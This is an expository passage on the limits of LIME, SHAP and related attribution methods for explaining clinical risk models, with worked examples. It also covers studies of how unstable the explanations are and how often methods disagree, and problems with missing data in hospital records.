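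Reassuringly, a small change in the model produces only a limited change in LIME's coefficients. If the model's output is a sum of separate curves, one for each variable, each coefficient depends only on its own variable's curve. For a linear model, each coefficient is the model's weight for that variable multiplied by a difference, which is the average artificial value in the patient's range minus the average of the other ranges' averages.

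However, the gap can give a coefficient a misleading sign. Suppose a linear model adds 0.05 to the risk for each mmol/l of lactate, and the four ranges have average lactates of 0.9, 1.3, 1.8 and 5.0. A patient in the third range has a lactate above the median. The average of the other three ranges is 2.4, so the gap is 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6 and the coefficient is −0.03. LIME's output therefore shows this patient's lactate lowering the risk, although in this model more lactate always raises it. The sign is correct as a comparison with the other ranges, because a few very high values pull their average up. Many laboratory tests have similarly skewed distributions, and a reader of the bar chart would probably not consider their effect on the sign.

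The gap can also be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on a linear model with ten variables whose values were spread evenly between −10 and 10. LIME gave clear coefficients when it split each variable into four ranges. When it used five, the case fell in the middle range on every variable, the ranges on either side balanced out, and all ten coefficients dropped to nearly zero, even though the model still used every variable. So a clearly non-zero coefficient is evidence that the model uses an input, but a coefficient of zero is not evidence that the model ignores it.

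LIME also gives the same list, apart from sampling noise, to any two patients who fall in the same ranges on every variable. In the invented example, that applies to patients with lactates of 2.5 and 9.0 if both have low pressure. The surrogate has to give both patients the same risk, even if the network gives them very different ones. But a change in lactate from 2.39 to 2.41 can produce a very different list because it crosses a boundary between ranges.

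### Shapley values for the same patient

SHAP instead uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For the invented patient, the calculation starts with both variables out of range, at a risk of 0.10, and brings them into range one at a time. Lactate adds 0.10 if it comes first, raising the risk from 0.10 to 0.20, and 0.40 if it comes second, raising it from 0.20 to 0.60. Its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, here 0.25. Pressure also gets 0.25, and the two add up to 0.50, the full rise in risk from 0.10 to 0.60.

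LIME also gave 0.25 at *w* = 1, but it matches the Shapley values there only because the example has two variables. Suppose a network gave a risk of 0.60 when three variables were all in range and zero otherwise. The Shapley values would be 0.20 each, while LIME with equal weights would give 0.15 each.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, considered explanations that give each input a contribution and add the contributions up. They showed that only one solution has three desirable properties, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the contributions add up to the prediction, which LIME's do not. Missingness means that an absent input has a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds more than before,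 its contribution does not fall.

Each added variable doubles the number of combinations to check, so eleven variables give 2,048 and forty give more than a trillion. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, therefore samples combinations and estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already described LIME's published examples as approximate Shapley values with a different weighting. Kernel SHAP's weights depend on how many of the patient's values each artificial patient shares, and they force the surrogate to match both the patient's score and the starting score exactly. Garreau and von Luxburg note that Kernel SHAP also differs from LIME in not cutting the variables into ranges.

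The uniqueness result leaves open what it means for an input to be absent. The calculation above replaced absent values with out-of-range ones, whereas SHAP software usually averages the network's output over values taken from a reference population. If a quarter of that population had high lactate, a quarter had low pressure and the two were unrelated, the average risk would be about 0.17, and the invented patient's Shapley values would be about 0.22 each instead of 0.25. A SHAP chart therefore compares a patient with a particular population and depends on which population the hospital uses.

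Padmanabhan and colleagues show a SHAP chart for one patient in their heart disease dataset. It explains the prediction of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Chest pain type lowered the predicted risk by 0.15, and the slope of one segment of the exercise ECG raised it by 0.14. The contributions of all the variables added up to −0.19, which put the patient about 36% below the average risk. The researchers advise against using such values to compare patients from different subgroups or to describe how a variable relates to risk in general.

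### Choosing the neighbourhood

In the invented example, LIME's explanation depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. The table again uses four equally common kinds of artificial patient. The last column is R², the share of the weighted variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

| *w* | Each coefficient | Surrogate's risk for the patient (network: 0.60) | Surrogate's risk with both moved (network: 0.10) | R² |
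|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.567 | −0.033 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.598 | −0.148 | 0.97 |

As *w* shrinks, the coefficients rise towards 0.40, the effect of changing one variable while holding the other fixed. Each value is the best fit for a different neighbourhood, so none of them is the true one.

R² doesn't help much with the choice. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may fail if the model is strongly non-linear even near the case, and they suggest checking the surrogate's fit on the artificial cases. Here, the surrogate with the best fit predicts a negative risk of death for patients with both variables changed, because those patients have very little weight in the fit. According to the documentation of ELI5, another software library that includes a version of LIME, a high score may only mean that the neighbourhood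 is too small to be interesting or that the artificial data are too easy to fit.

The default neighbourhood is so wide that an artificial patient who differs from the real one on every variable still has a weight of 0.41, however many variables there are. With eleven numerical variables cut into quartiles, the average artificial patient differs on about eight of them, and the chance of matching on all eleven is about one in four million, so nearly all of the 5,000 artificial patients are very unlike the real one. At large widths, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula reduces each coefficient to the average risk of all artificial patients in the range minus the average risk of those outside it. The explanation is then mostly a comparison across the whole artificial population, although the software presents it as local.

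A narrower width can make the explanation less reliable. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a model trained on wine data at several widths, one coefficient changed sign as the width changed. Narrow widths also need many more artificial cases to give steady results. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory. Large widths make the coefficients more dependable, but they lose some of the focus on the individual patient that LIME was meant to provide. The default is also partly a convention. According to SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, the R version of LIME sets the width to √*d*, a third wider than in the Python version.

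Developers can check a model for interactions by trying several widths. If the model has none, the formula gives the same coefficients at every width. If a coefficient changes by more than the sampling noise, as it does in the table, the model has an interaction that the list doesn't show.

Changing the width does not correct how tabular LIME measures distance. For the patient with a lactate of 4.2, LIME treats an artificial lactate of 2.3 as outside the patient's range and one of 15 as inside it, although 2.3 is much closer to 4.2. It also counts a move to the next range the same as a move to the farthest one.

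With this crude distance, LIME can give weight to an input that has no effect near the patient. Suppose a network gives a risk of 0.60 to patients with both high lactate and low pressure, and zero to everyone else. A patient with high lactate and normal pressure has a risk of zero, and changing the lactate alone doesn't alter it. In the simple two-range set-up with equal weights, LIME still gives this patient's lactate a coefficient of 0.30, because some artificial patients share the high lactate and also have low pressure. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in a small decision tree that was flat except for one bump. They expect it to be less visible in models with many variables, where such alignments are less common.

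### Patients who could not exist

LIME draws each variable separately, so it ignores correlations. A hospital table might include both creatinine and the estimated kidney filtration rate, which laboratories calculate from creatinine, age and sex. When creatinine is high, the filtration rate has to be low, but LIME will still generate patients with severely raised creatinine and normal filtration. It will also generate patients whose diastolic pressure is higher than their systolic pressure.

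The network also has to predict a risk for the impossible patients LIME generates, although its training data included no one like them. Nothing in that data pushed these predictions towards sensible values, but LIME still uses them to fit the surrogate. A clinician may then see a coefficient that depends partly on these predictions.

The problem is easiest to see when two columns always agree, for example because a table records the same test twice. One network might use only the first copy and another only the second. They would give every real patient the same risk, since their outputs differ only when the two copies disagree. But LIME and Kernel SHAP would each credit the first column for one network and the second column for the other. Both explanations would be faithful, because the two networks perform different calculations.

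Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for SHAP in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. In their example, all the real data lie on the diagonal of a square, so the two inputs are always equal. Changing the model's values away from the diagonal can alter the SHAP values without affecting any prediction on real data, so a developer who tests the model only on real patients would not notice the change.

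Drawing more realistic artificial patients would help. ELI5's documentation describes generating fake data as the main issue with LIME, and the library can sample from an estimate of the real data's distribution. SHAP also has a version that fills in absent values from patients who resemble the real one on the remaining values. Estimating which values go together is much harder than drawing each variable separately, so the most widely used SHAP software takes the simpler approach. The realistic version of SHAP also splits credit equally between two identical columns, even if the network uses only one. That might suit a clinician who cares about the test result, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know what happens when one of the columns stops arriving.

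### When a local explanation is informative

Even with perfect sampling, one patient's explanation may reveal very little about the network. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. Before seeing the explanation, a user knows the patient's score and perhaps something general about the model, such as that it is a decision tree with at most three levels of questions. Many models fit that knowledge. The explanation rules some of them out, but it is informative only if the remaining models form a less complex set, as measured by how well the models in the set can fit randomly assigned labels.

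The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as each input changes. For a linear model, the gradient and one prediction together determine the whole model. If the model may be any smooth function, the gradient at one patient's exact values puts no useful limit on any other patient's score, because the function can have any slope at that point and then bend away immediately. Similar results hold for functions made of straight pieces, such as those computed by networks of units like the one in the introduction.

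SHAP uses the model's behaviour over a much larger area, but this doesn't always make it informative. Günther and colleagues prove that it is informative for decision trees of limited depth, given enough test points, but not for trees of unlimited depth. It isn't informative even for additive models whose curves can be arbitrarily jagged. For these models, SHAP correctly reports how far each curve's value for the patient lies above or below the curve's average, but the user learns nothing useful about the curve at other values.

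An explanation can therefore be accurate and still fail this test. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision. They reply that these methods all probe the model beyond that single case, so the results should reveal something about how it behaves more widely. That seems reasonable for a developer looking for faults. A clinician checking whether a mistyped potassium value affected one score needs less, and the theorems do not show that an explanation fails at that task.

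The negative results also assume that the user knows almost nothing about the model. A clinical network whose output changes slowly from one patient to the next belongs to a simpler set of models, for which gradients are informative if the user knows the network is in that set. It remains unclear how slowly the output must change for this to be useful in practice. The results apply less directly to tabular LIME, because Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate gradient, while the default version for tables compares averages over wide ranges. The SHAP result suggests that covering more of the data would not by itself solve the problem, but it does not prove this for LIME.

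Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and high-risk uses unless the developer supplies more information, and they doubt that such explanations would satisfy the EU's AI Act. The developer could, for example, guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the patient. A LIME list that stays the same as the patient's values change does not provide that guarantee. The invented patient would get the same list at a lactate of 2.5, 4.2 or 9.0 even if the network's risk changed sharply between those values, because LIME put all three into one range before it queried the network.

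## Repeated explanations of the same patient in small clinical datasets

LIME draws its artificial patients at random, so two runs on the same patient and the same network can produce different explanations. *DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) measured this variation on three public medical datasets: breast cancer (699 records), liver disease (583) and hepatitis (155, of which it used the 80 without missing values). Zafar and Khan trained a random forest and a small neural network on each dataset, then ran LIME ten times on one randomly chosen test patient.

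They compared the lists using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of variables on either list that appear on both. Two lists of five that share four variables contain six different variables in total, so their distance is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. The table shows the average distance between LIME's lists for one patient.

| Dataset | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.09 | 0.58 |
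| Liver disease | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Hepatitis | 0.16 | 0.39 |

At a distance of 0.58, two lists of equal length share only about six in ten variables. These figures come from only one patient per dataset, so they show that large variation can happen but not how often it does. The measure also ignores the order and weights of the variables, which can change even when the lists contain the same variables.

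Variables with similar coefficients are the most likely to switch order between runs. Suppose LIME would give two variables coefficients of 0.012 and 0.010 if it could draw unlimited artificial patients, and the surrogate's prediction typically differs from the network's predicted risk by 0.1. With 5,000 equally weighted artificial patients, a quarter of them in the real patient's range on each variable, each coefficient varies by about 0.003 between runs. The two variables then appear in the wrong order in about a third of runs. If the list has room for only one of them, which one appears can change between runs. Using four times as many artificial patients would halve the variation in the coefficients.

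LIME's lists were much less stable for the neural networks than for the random forests. This fits the argument in *Position* (2026) that stability is a property of the model and method together. A developer who finds LIME stable on one model therefore can't assume it will be stable on another.

### Replacing artificial patients with real ones

Zafar and Khan's remedy, DLIME, removes the random sampling. It groups the training patients by repeatedly merging the two most similar groups, stopping when the next merge would join groups that are much further apart. This left two groups in each of the three datasets. To explain a new patient, DLIME finds the most similar training patient and fits a linear regression to the real patients in that patient's group. Every step gives the same result each time, so the distance between repeated explanations was zero in all six tests.

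DLIME fits each surrogate to a much smaller and less local set of cases than LIME does. The hepatitis model had 64 training patients, so the two clusters contained 32 on average, and DLIME had to fit a regression with up to about 20 variables to one of them. LIME would have used 5,000 artificial patients. Using just two clusters also defines similarity between patients very broadly. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that a small dataset may produce poor clusters and make the local predictions less accurate, but they did not measure how closely DLIME's surrogates matched the models.

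A developer could also make LIME repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which artificial patients it draws. This would reduce the distance between runs to zero without making the list more accurate. A different seed would still give a different list, but the clinician would not see it.

### Borrowing patients from a larger dataset

*ITL-LIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses real patients, but addresses the shortage of them by adding cases from a larger dataset with the same variables but a different population. In one test, the network to be explained used the records of 763 people in the US Virgin Islands, and the added cases came from 96,738 people on the US mainland.

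ITL-LIME divides the larger dataset into 15 clusters, each with a real person at its centre. For a given patient, it finds the closest centre with the same diagnosis label and takes the people in that cluster. It then adds the patient's nearest neighbours from the small dataset. A separate neural network, an encoder, helps set each case's weight. The encoder learns a measure of similarity between records by matching each record to a copy in which random values have replaced some of the originals. ITL-LIME then fits a surrogate to the weighted cases, as LIME does.

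Raza and colleagues tested this on four small datasets, two on diabetes from the Virgin Islands and Guam and two on student depression from East and South India. The borrowed student records came from a set of 11,440 from Western India. They explained 40 cases from each small dataset for each of two models, a deep network and a support vector machine (an older type of classifier).

The table gives the results for the deep networks. Fidelity here is an F1 score from 0 to 1 that measures how well the surrogate reproduces the network's yes-or-no predictions. Sensitivity is the change in the explanation divided by a small random change in the patient's values, so a lower number means a steadier explanation.

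| Small dataset | Fidelity: LIME | Fidelity: DLIME | Fidelity: ITL-LIME | Sensitivity: LIME | Sensitivity: DLIME | Sensitivity: ITL-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virgin Islands (763) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Guam (523) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 1.19 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| East India (650) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| South India (625) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

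DLIME matched the networks better than LIME did on all four datasets, so the loss of accuracy that Zafar and Khan feared did not appear here. But these datasets are several times larger than the 80 hepatitis records, and a surrogate fitted to real people has an advantage if the test cases are also real people. ITL-LIME did better still, but its fidelity on the diabetes data stayed below 0.7, so its surrogates still misrepresented many of the network's predictions.

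The encoder seems to account for less than half of the improvement. For the support vector machine on the Guam data, fidelity fell from 0.70 to 0.67 when Raza and colleagues replaced the encoder with LIME's usual weighting, still well above LIME's 0.58.

To measure stability, they ran each method five times and compared the three most important variables from each run using Jaccard similarity, where 1 means identical lists. LIME scored between 0.79 and 0.86 for the deep networks, while DLIME and ITL-LIME both scored 1. Two lists of three that differ by one variable have a similarity of 0.5, so an average of 0.79 could mean that about 42% of pairs differed by one variable. ITL-LIME is less certain than DLIME to repeat its perfect score, because its clustering and encoder training still include random steps.

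S-LIME, a version of LIME that uses a statistical test to set the number of artificial patients, also raised stability on the Virgin Islands network from 0.79 to 0.97. Its fidelity there was 0.64, higher than LIME's but lower than that of the two methods that use real patients.

Raza and colleagues also found that ITL-LIME's surrogates agreed better with people's actual diagnoses. This is not evidence of faithfulness, because a surrogate meant to explain the network should reproduce the network's mistakes too.

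### Three sources of variation in SHAP

SHAP results can also vary between runs. Kernel SHAP software samples combinations of variables and often draws the reference population, called the background, at random. Retraining the network can change the explanation too, even if the new network is just as accurate.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared retraining with repeated draws of the background. One dataset contains 392 women of Pima Indian heritage, with eight variables for predicting diabetes. Eight variables have only 256 combinations, and the researchers allowed enough evaluations to cover them all, so the background was the main remaining source of variation for a fixed network.

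The researchers drew five sets of 100 background patients and compared every pair of runs. For one type of neural network, the three most important variables changed in 30% of comparisons, and the most important variable changed in 6%. When the researchers used all 313 training patients as the background, the share of comparisons with a change rounded to zero. A hospital with a small dataset and few variables can therefore remove this variation with little computation by using every training patient.

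With more variables, using the full background does not make explanations fully repeatable. A loan dataset in the same study has 16 variables, which give 65,536 combinations, and the researchers tested up to 1,024 of them. The top three variables still changed in roughly 9–13% of comparisons for the two neural networks with the full background, probably because each run sampled different combinations.

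The problem was much worse on a heart rhythm dataset with 420 patients and 278 variables. The top three variables changed in 78–84% of comparisons, and the top one changed in 34–38%. Both the background and the combinations varied here, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Retraining generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the background on the two small datasets, diabetes and loans, although this depended on the model. Redrawing the background caused more on two datasets with about 45,000 records each. Hwang and colleagues suggest that models trained on little data differ more from one another. More computation can't remove this variation, and trying to remove it may be wrong. If a supplier retrains a network and it gives the same patient the same score for different reasons, a faithful list of those reasons should change.

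Most of these changes in ranking came from small changes in the scores, which can reorder variables with similar scores. The explanations appeared stable on the researchers' measure of overall change in scores, even though the lists that people would read kept changing. Explanations could also be unstable when the model was confident in its prediction. One loan applicant had a 94% predicted chance of being a bad credit risk, but no variable appeared in the top three in more than three of the five runs.

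Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how often each variable ranks near the top. A clinician could then see, for example, that creatinine was in the top three in every run but potassium and age swapped ranks between runs.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 cases per dataset. They measured how far down the ranked list of variables one could go before the scores of different variables overlapped between runs. On a diabetes dataset, SHAP's scores were nearly identical across runs, and its ranking was more reliable than LIME's for every patient when the model was a random forest. On a heart disease dataset, SHAP did at least as well as LIME for 74% of patients, and LIME did at least as well as SHAP for 36% (ties count in both figures). SHAP looks better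 here than in the results of Hwang and colleagues, probably because Conti and colleagues did not redraw the background for each run.

LIME may do worst on unusual patients. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the artificial data it generates make explanations unstable where real data are sparse, which is a particular concern in a dataset with only a few dozen cases of a disease.

### When methods disagree about one prediction

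Even if every explanation method gave repeatable results, different methods could still disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

The data scientists saw a disagreement when two methods named different top variables, ranked them differently or gave one of them opposite signs. They did not expect the numbers to match, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. Krishna and colleagues used these criteria to define six measures of disagreement and applied them to six explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Gradient × Input. For methods that use random sampling, they drew either enough samples for the results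 to settle or far more than earlier work recommended, so random noise can't explain most of the disagreement.

The study used no clinical data. Its dataset closest in form to a table of laboratory values was a criminal justice dataset with seven variables. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the variables in roughly opposite orders for at least several defendants. Disagreement was generally at least as strong for the neural network as for a logistic regression. It was worse on news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. But on photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both used the same large image regions.

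Some disagreement between methods is legitimate, like the two correct but different scores for creatinine in the introduction's one-unit network. But a user who doesn't know what each method measures has no principled way to choose between them.

Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of whom had taken part in the interviews. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it and Gradient × Input in 7%. In about a third of cases, they gave reasons such as the theory behind a method or how recently it was published. In another third, they judged by plausibility, choosing the explanation that better matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had seen such disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and another 36% had no clear way to resolve them.

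### Five models of hepatitis C

Models with similar accuracy can also have different explanations. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) trained five models on 615 records with 12 variables, mostly blood tests, to distinguish blood donors from patients with hepatitis, fibrosis (scarring of the liver) or cirrhosis (severe scarring). None of the five was a deep network; three each combine many decision trees, and the others were a logistic regression and a support vector machine.

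All five models classified 94–95% of the 123 test patients correctly. Their performance differed more than this suggests, because 88% of the records came from donors and the test set contained only 15 patients with liver disease. In repeated tests on different parts of the data, accuracy ranged from 88% for the logistic regression to 95% for the best tree model.

Alalawi used SHAP to rank the variables in each model by average importance and compared the rankings by correlation, where 1 means the same order. The rankings from the three tree models had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with one another. Their correlations with the logistic regression ranking were 0.62 to 0.64, and with the support vector machine ranking 0.52 to 0.57, but the liver enzyme AST ranked first in all five models.

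Alalawi attributes the differences to the type of model, but the explanation method also changed. The Shapley values for the tree models were exact, calculated from the structure of the trees, while those for the other two models were Kernel SHAP estimates with a background of just 30 summary points. Some of the difference between the tree models and the others may therefore come from how the values were calculated.

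The study also compared SHAP's top five variables with LIME's. The two lists shared between one and four variables, with averages from 2.5 for the logistic regression to 4.0 for the random forest. Two random lists of five from 12 variables would share about 2.1 on average, so the agreement for the logistic regression was little better than chance. However, the SHAP lists came from averages over 50 patients and all disease stages, while each LIME list described one patient at one stage. A model can rely mainly on AST overall but on another variable for a particular patient, so a low overlap does not show that either method was wrong.

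The LIME results for a single cirrhosis patient are more troubling. The liver enzyme GGT counted towards cirrhosis in three of the models and against it in the other two, so a clinician would get opposite accounts of the same blood test depending on which model the hospital used. The models may have used GGT differently, but Alalawi did not measure how much LIME's results varied between runs, so random sampling could also have contributed to the disagreement.

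### Why agreement and stability are not enough

The explanations in the hepatitis study agreed most clearly on cholinesterase, an enzyme made by liver cells. Its level falls when many of these cells die. It was among SHAP's top five variables for all five models and among LIME's top five for cirrhosis in the three tree models. Alalawi considers this informative because the two methods work differently. That is reasonable for the tree models, where SHAP used the trees' structure and LIME used only their outputs. The agreement is good evidence that these models use cholinesterase, but the evidence linking the enzyme to cirrhosis comes from separate clinical research.

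Kernel SHAP and LIME are much less independent of each other. Both rely on altered records, so they can agree because they share a weakness. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) found this pattern in explanations of how a language model classified medical abstracts. SHAP and LIME had an average agreement of 0.31, where 1 means identical lists of words, while SHAP's agreement with a method that uses the model's internal calculations was 0.19.

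A model can even be built to exploit this shared weakness. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites an attack that makes a biased model behave differently on unrealistic data so that its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. For example, a network could base real patients' scores on their type of insurance but switch to laboratory values whenever a record contained an impossible combination of results. If most of the altered records were impossible, both methods would attribute the scores to laboratory values, and a hospital that compared the two explanations would find nothing wrong.

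Developers can also train a network so that two explanation methods agree more, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives them a way to control how much the methods disagree. The agreement is useful if training makes the network simpler in a way that both methods describe well. But once agreement is a training target, it is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful.

Stability has a similar limitation, and Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a completely unfaithful method can get a perfect score on their measure. Hwang and colleagues found an example in practice when they replaced the SHAP background with a summary made of cluster centres. The results varied little between runs but often differed from those obtained with the full background. For a decision tree trained on one of the large credit datasets, the top three variables differed noticeably from the full-background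 result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random backgrounds.

A good local fit doesn't guarantee stable attributions either. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* reports that, on US census data, changing how LIME represented numerical variables changed its attributions but barely affected how well its surrogates fit.

An explanation can be stable, fit the network exactly on real patients and still attribute the risk to the wrong variable. Suppose a cluster contains four patients with creatinine values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 mg/dl. A network predicts risks of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 for them because its output rises only when creatinine exceeds 3.5 mg/dl. The patients' potassium values are 4, 4, 4 and 6 mmol/l, but the network does not use potassium. Each time a linear regression is fitted to these patients, it reproduces all four risks with a coefficient of 0.2 for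 potassium and zero for creatinine.

Methods that fit a surrogate to real patients, such as DLIME and ITL-LIME, can make this error. Ordinary LIME largely avoids it by varying creatinine and potassium separately, but it generates patients who could not exist. A clinician who saw potassium at the top of the surrogate's list might suspect a damaged blood sample, repeat the test and get a normal result of 4. The surrogate's predicted risk would then fall from 0.5 to 0.1, but the network's would stay at 0.5.

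## Hospital record sequences: six explanation methods compared

In a table such as the heart disease dataset, every patient has one cholesterol value, always in the same column, whereas a hospital record may contain forty creatinine results or none. To explain a prediction based on such a record, a method has to divide the prediction among hundreds or thousands of time-stamped events, and no two patients have the same list.

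### Missing tests carry information

Doctors order tests for a reason, so the pattern of testing is a clue to how ill a patient is. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result. The study also compared the timing of orders with the results for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival more accurately for 118 of them.

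Timing is informative partly because hospitals draw routine blood samples early in the morning. A sample taken at another hour is more likely to come from a patient with worrying symptoms. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed this rhythm to the body clock, but at least part of it was later traced to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

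Sicker patients also tend to have more data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care (*Hidden in plain sight*, 2014). On a standard scale of physical health, where higher classes mean worse health, patients in the fourth class had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the first.

A missing result can therefore be a good sign, because nobody thought the test was necessary. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) warns that changes in clinical practice can change what a missing result indicates and make a model less accurate. The hospital in the earlier example would cause this problem by ordering lactate for everyone on admission.

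Many networks need a value in every slot, so developers fill the gaps before training. *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* (2026) describes a typical procedure for MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible database of hospital records. The researchers divided each stay into hourly steps and repeated the last known value until a new one arrived. If a patient never had a particular measurement, they entered a standard, clinically normal value.

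Filling gaps this way can produce explanations that cite measurements nobody took. A creatinine of 1.3 from Monday at 09:00 would fill 45 hourly slots before Wednesday's result replaced it, so an attribution method could assign importance to the creatinine at 15:00 on Tuesday, when there was no sample. For a patient who never had a lactate test, the explanation could list a normal lactate as a reason for low risk.

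Developers also decide which variables to keep, and an explanation can't include a variable they left out. *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) found that models of intensive care worked best after the researchers dropped variables with more than about 95–97.5% of their values missing, while models of long-term records worked best with every variable kept.

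### What it means to remove a result

Many explanation methods, and most tests of them, remove an input and measure the change in the score. There are several ways to remove an event from a record, and *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used three: deleting the event, replacing its value with the median for that variable, and replacing its value with the same patient's nearest other value in time.

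A small invented network shows how much the choice matters:

risk = 0.05 + 0.04 × (number of creatinine tests) + 0.20 × (latest creatinine − 1.0)

The patient from the introduction had a creatinine of 1.3 on Monday and 2.1 on Wednesday, so the risk is 0.35. The table shows how far the risk falls when an analyst removes one of the two results, assuming a median of 1.0.

| Method of removal | Fall in risk: Monday's 1.3 | Fall in risk: Wednesday's 2.1 |
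|---|---|---|
| Delete the event | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Replace with the median, 1.0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Replace with the patient's other value | 0 | 0.16 |

All six numbers are correct, but they measure slightly different things. This network's score depends on whether Monday's test was ordered, not on its value. Deletion removes both the order and the value, so it gives Monday's test some credit. The two kinds of replacement leave the order in place and measure only the effect of the value. They give different results for Wednesday because one compares the patient with a typical patient and the other with the patient's own condition on Monday.

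### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers score the faithfulness of an explanation by removing inputs and measuring how far the predicted probability falls. Comprehensiveness is the fall after removing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. A large fall suggests that the network used those inputs. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only the top-ranked inputs. A small fall is better here because it means that those inputs were nearly enough to produce the prediction.

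Suppose a network gives a patient a 60% risk of death. Removing the ten top-ranked events lowers it to 25%, so comprehensiveness is 0.35. Keeping only those ten events gives 52%, so sufficiency is 0.08. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, combined the two scores as follows:

comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

In this example, the result is 0.35 × 0.92, or about 0.32. Comprehensiveness is likely to account for most of the variation in this score. In Yeo and colleagues' mortality results, average comprehensiveness runs from almost zero to 0.20, depending on the method and network. Sufficiency rarely exceeds 0.25, so the second factor would usually lie between 0.75 and 1.

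### Integrated gradients

A plain gradient can be misleading when the predicted risk has levelled off. Suppose a network's predicted risk rises by 0.10 for each mmol/l of lactate between 1 and 4, then stays flat. For a patient with a lactate of 7, the gradient is zero, so Gradient × Input attributes none of the risk to lactate, even though the predicted risk is 0.30 higher than it would be at a lactate of 1.

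Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method starts from a reference case, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the patient's values, collecting gradients along the way. The attribution for input *i* is

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ*] dα

Here F is the network's output, *x* is the patient, *x*′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. The integral is the average gradient along the line. With a baseline lactate of 1, the gradient is 0.10 for the first half of the line and zero for the second, so the average is 0.05. The distance from 1 to 7 is 6, and 6 × 0.05 gives the full 0.30. Software approximates the average with a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues reported needing 20 to 300 calls to the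 network, and Fan and colleagues used 50 steps.

The attributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. Shapley values also add up to this difference but can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

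They also prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to patient, only integrated gradients always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the type of method and the path in advance, so they don't show that integrated gradients is the only reasonable method.

The attribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline lactate were 3, the same patient's lactate would receive only 0.10. With hospital records, the baseline determines whether the attribution reflects only a test's result or also the fact that staff ordered it. A network represents each event as a list of numbers, and Yeo and colleagues tried two baselines for these lists. A list of zeros comes close to representing no event, so the attribution includes the effect of having the test. A baseline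 with the variable's median value keeps the test and changes only its result. Yeo and colleagues chose the median because it scored better on faithfulness. But with that baseline, lactate would receive no attribution even if the network relied entirely on whether staff ordered the test.

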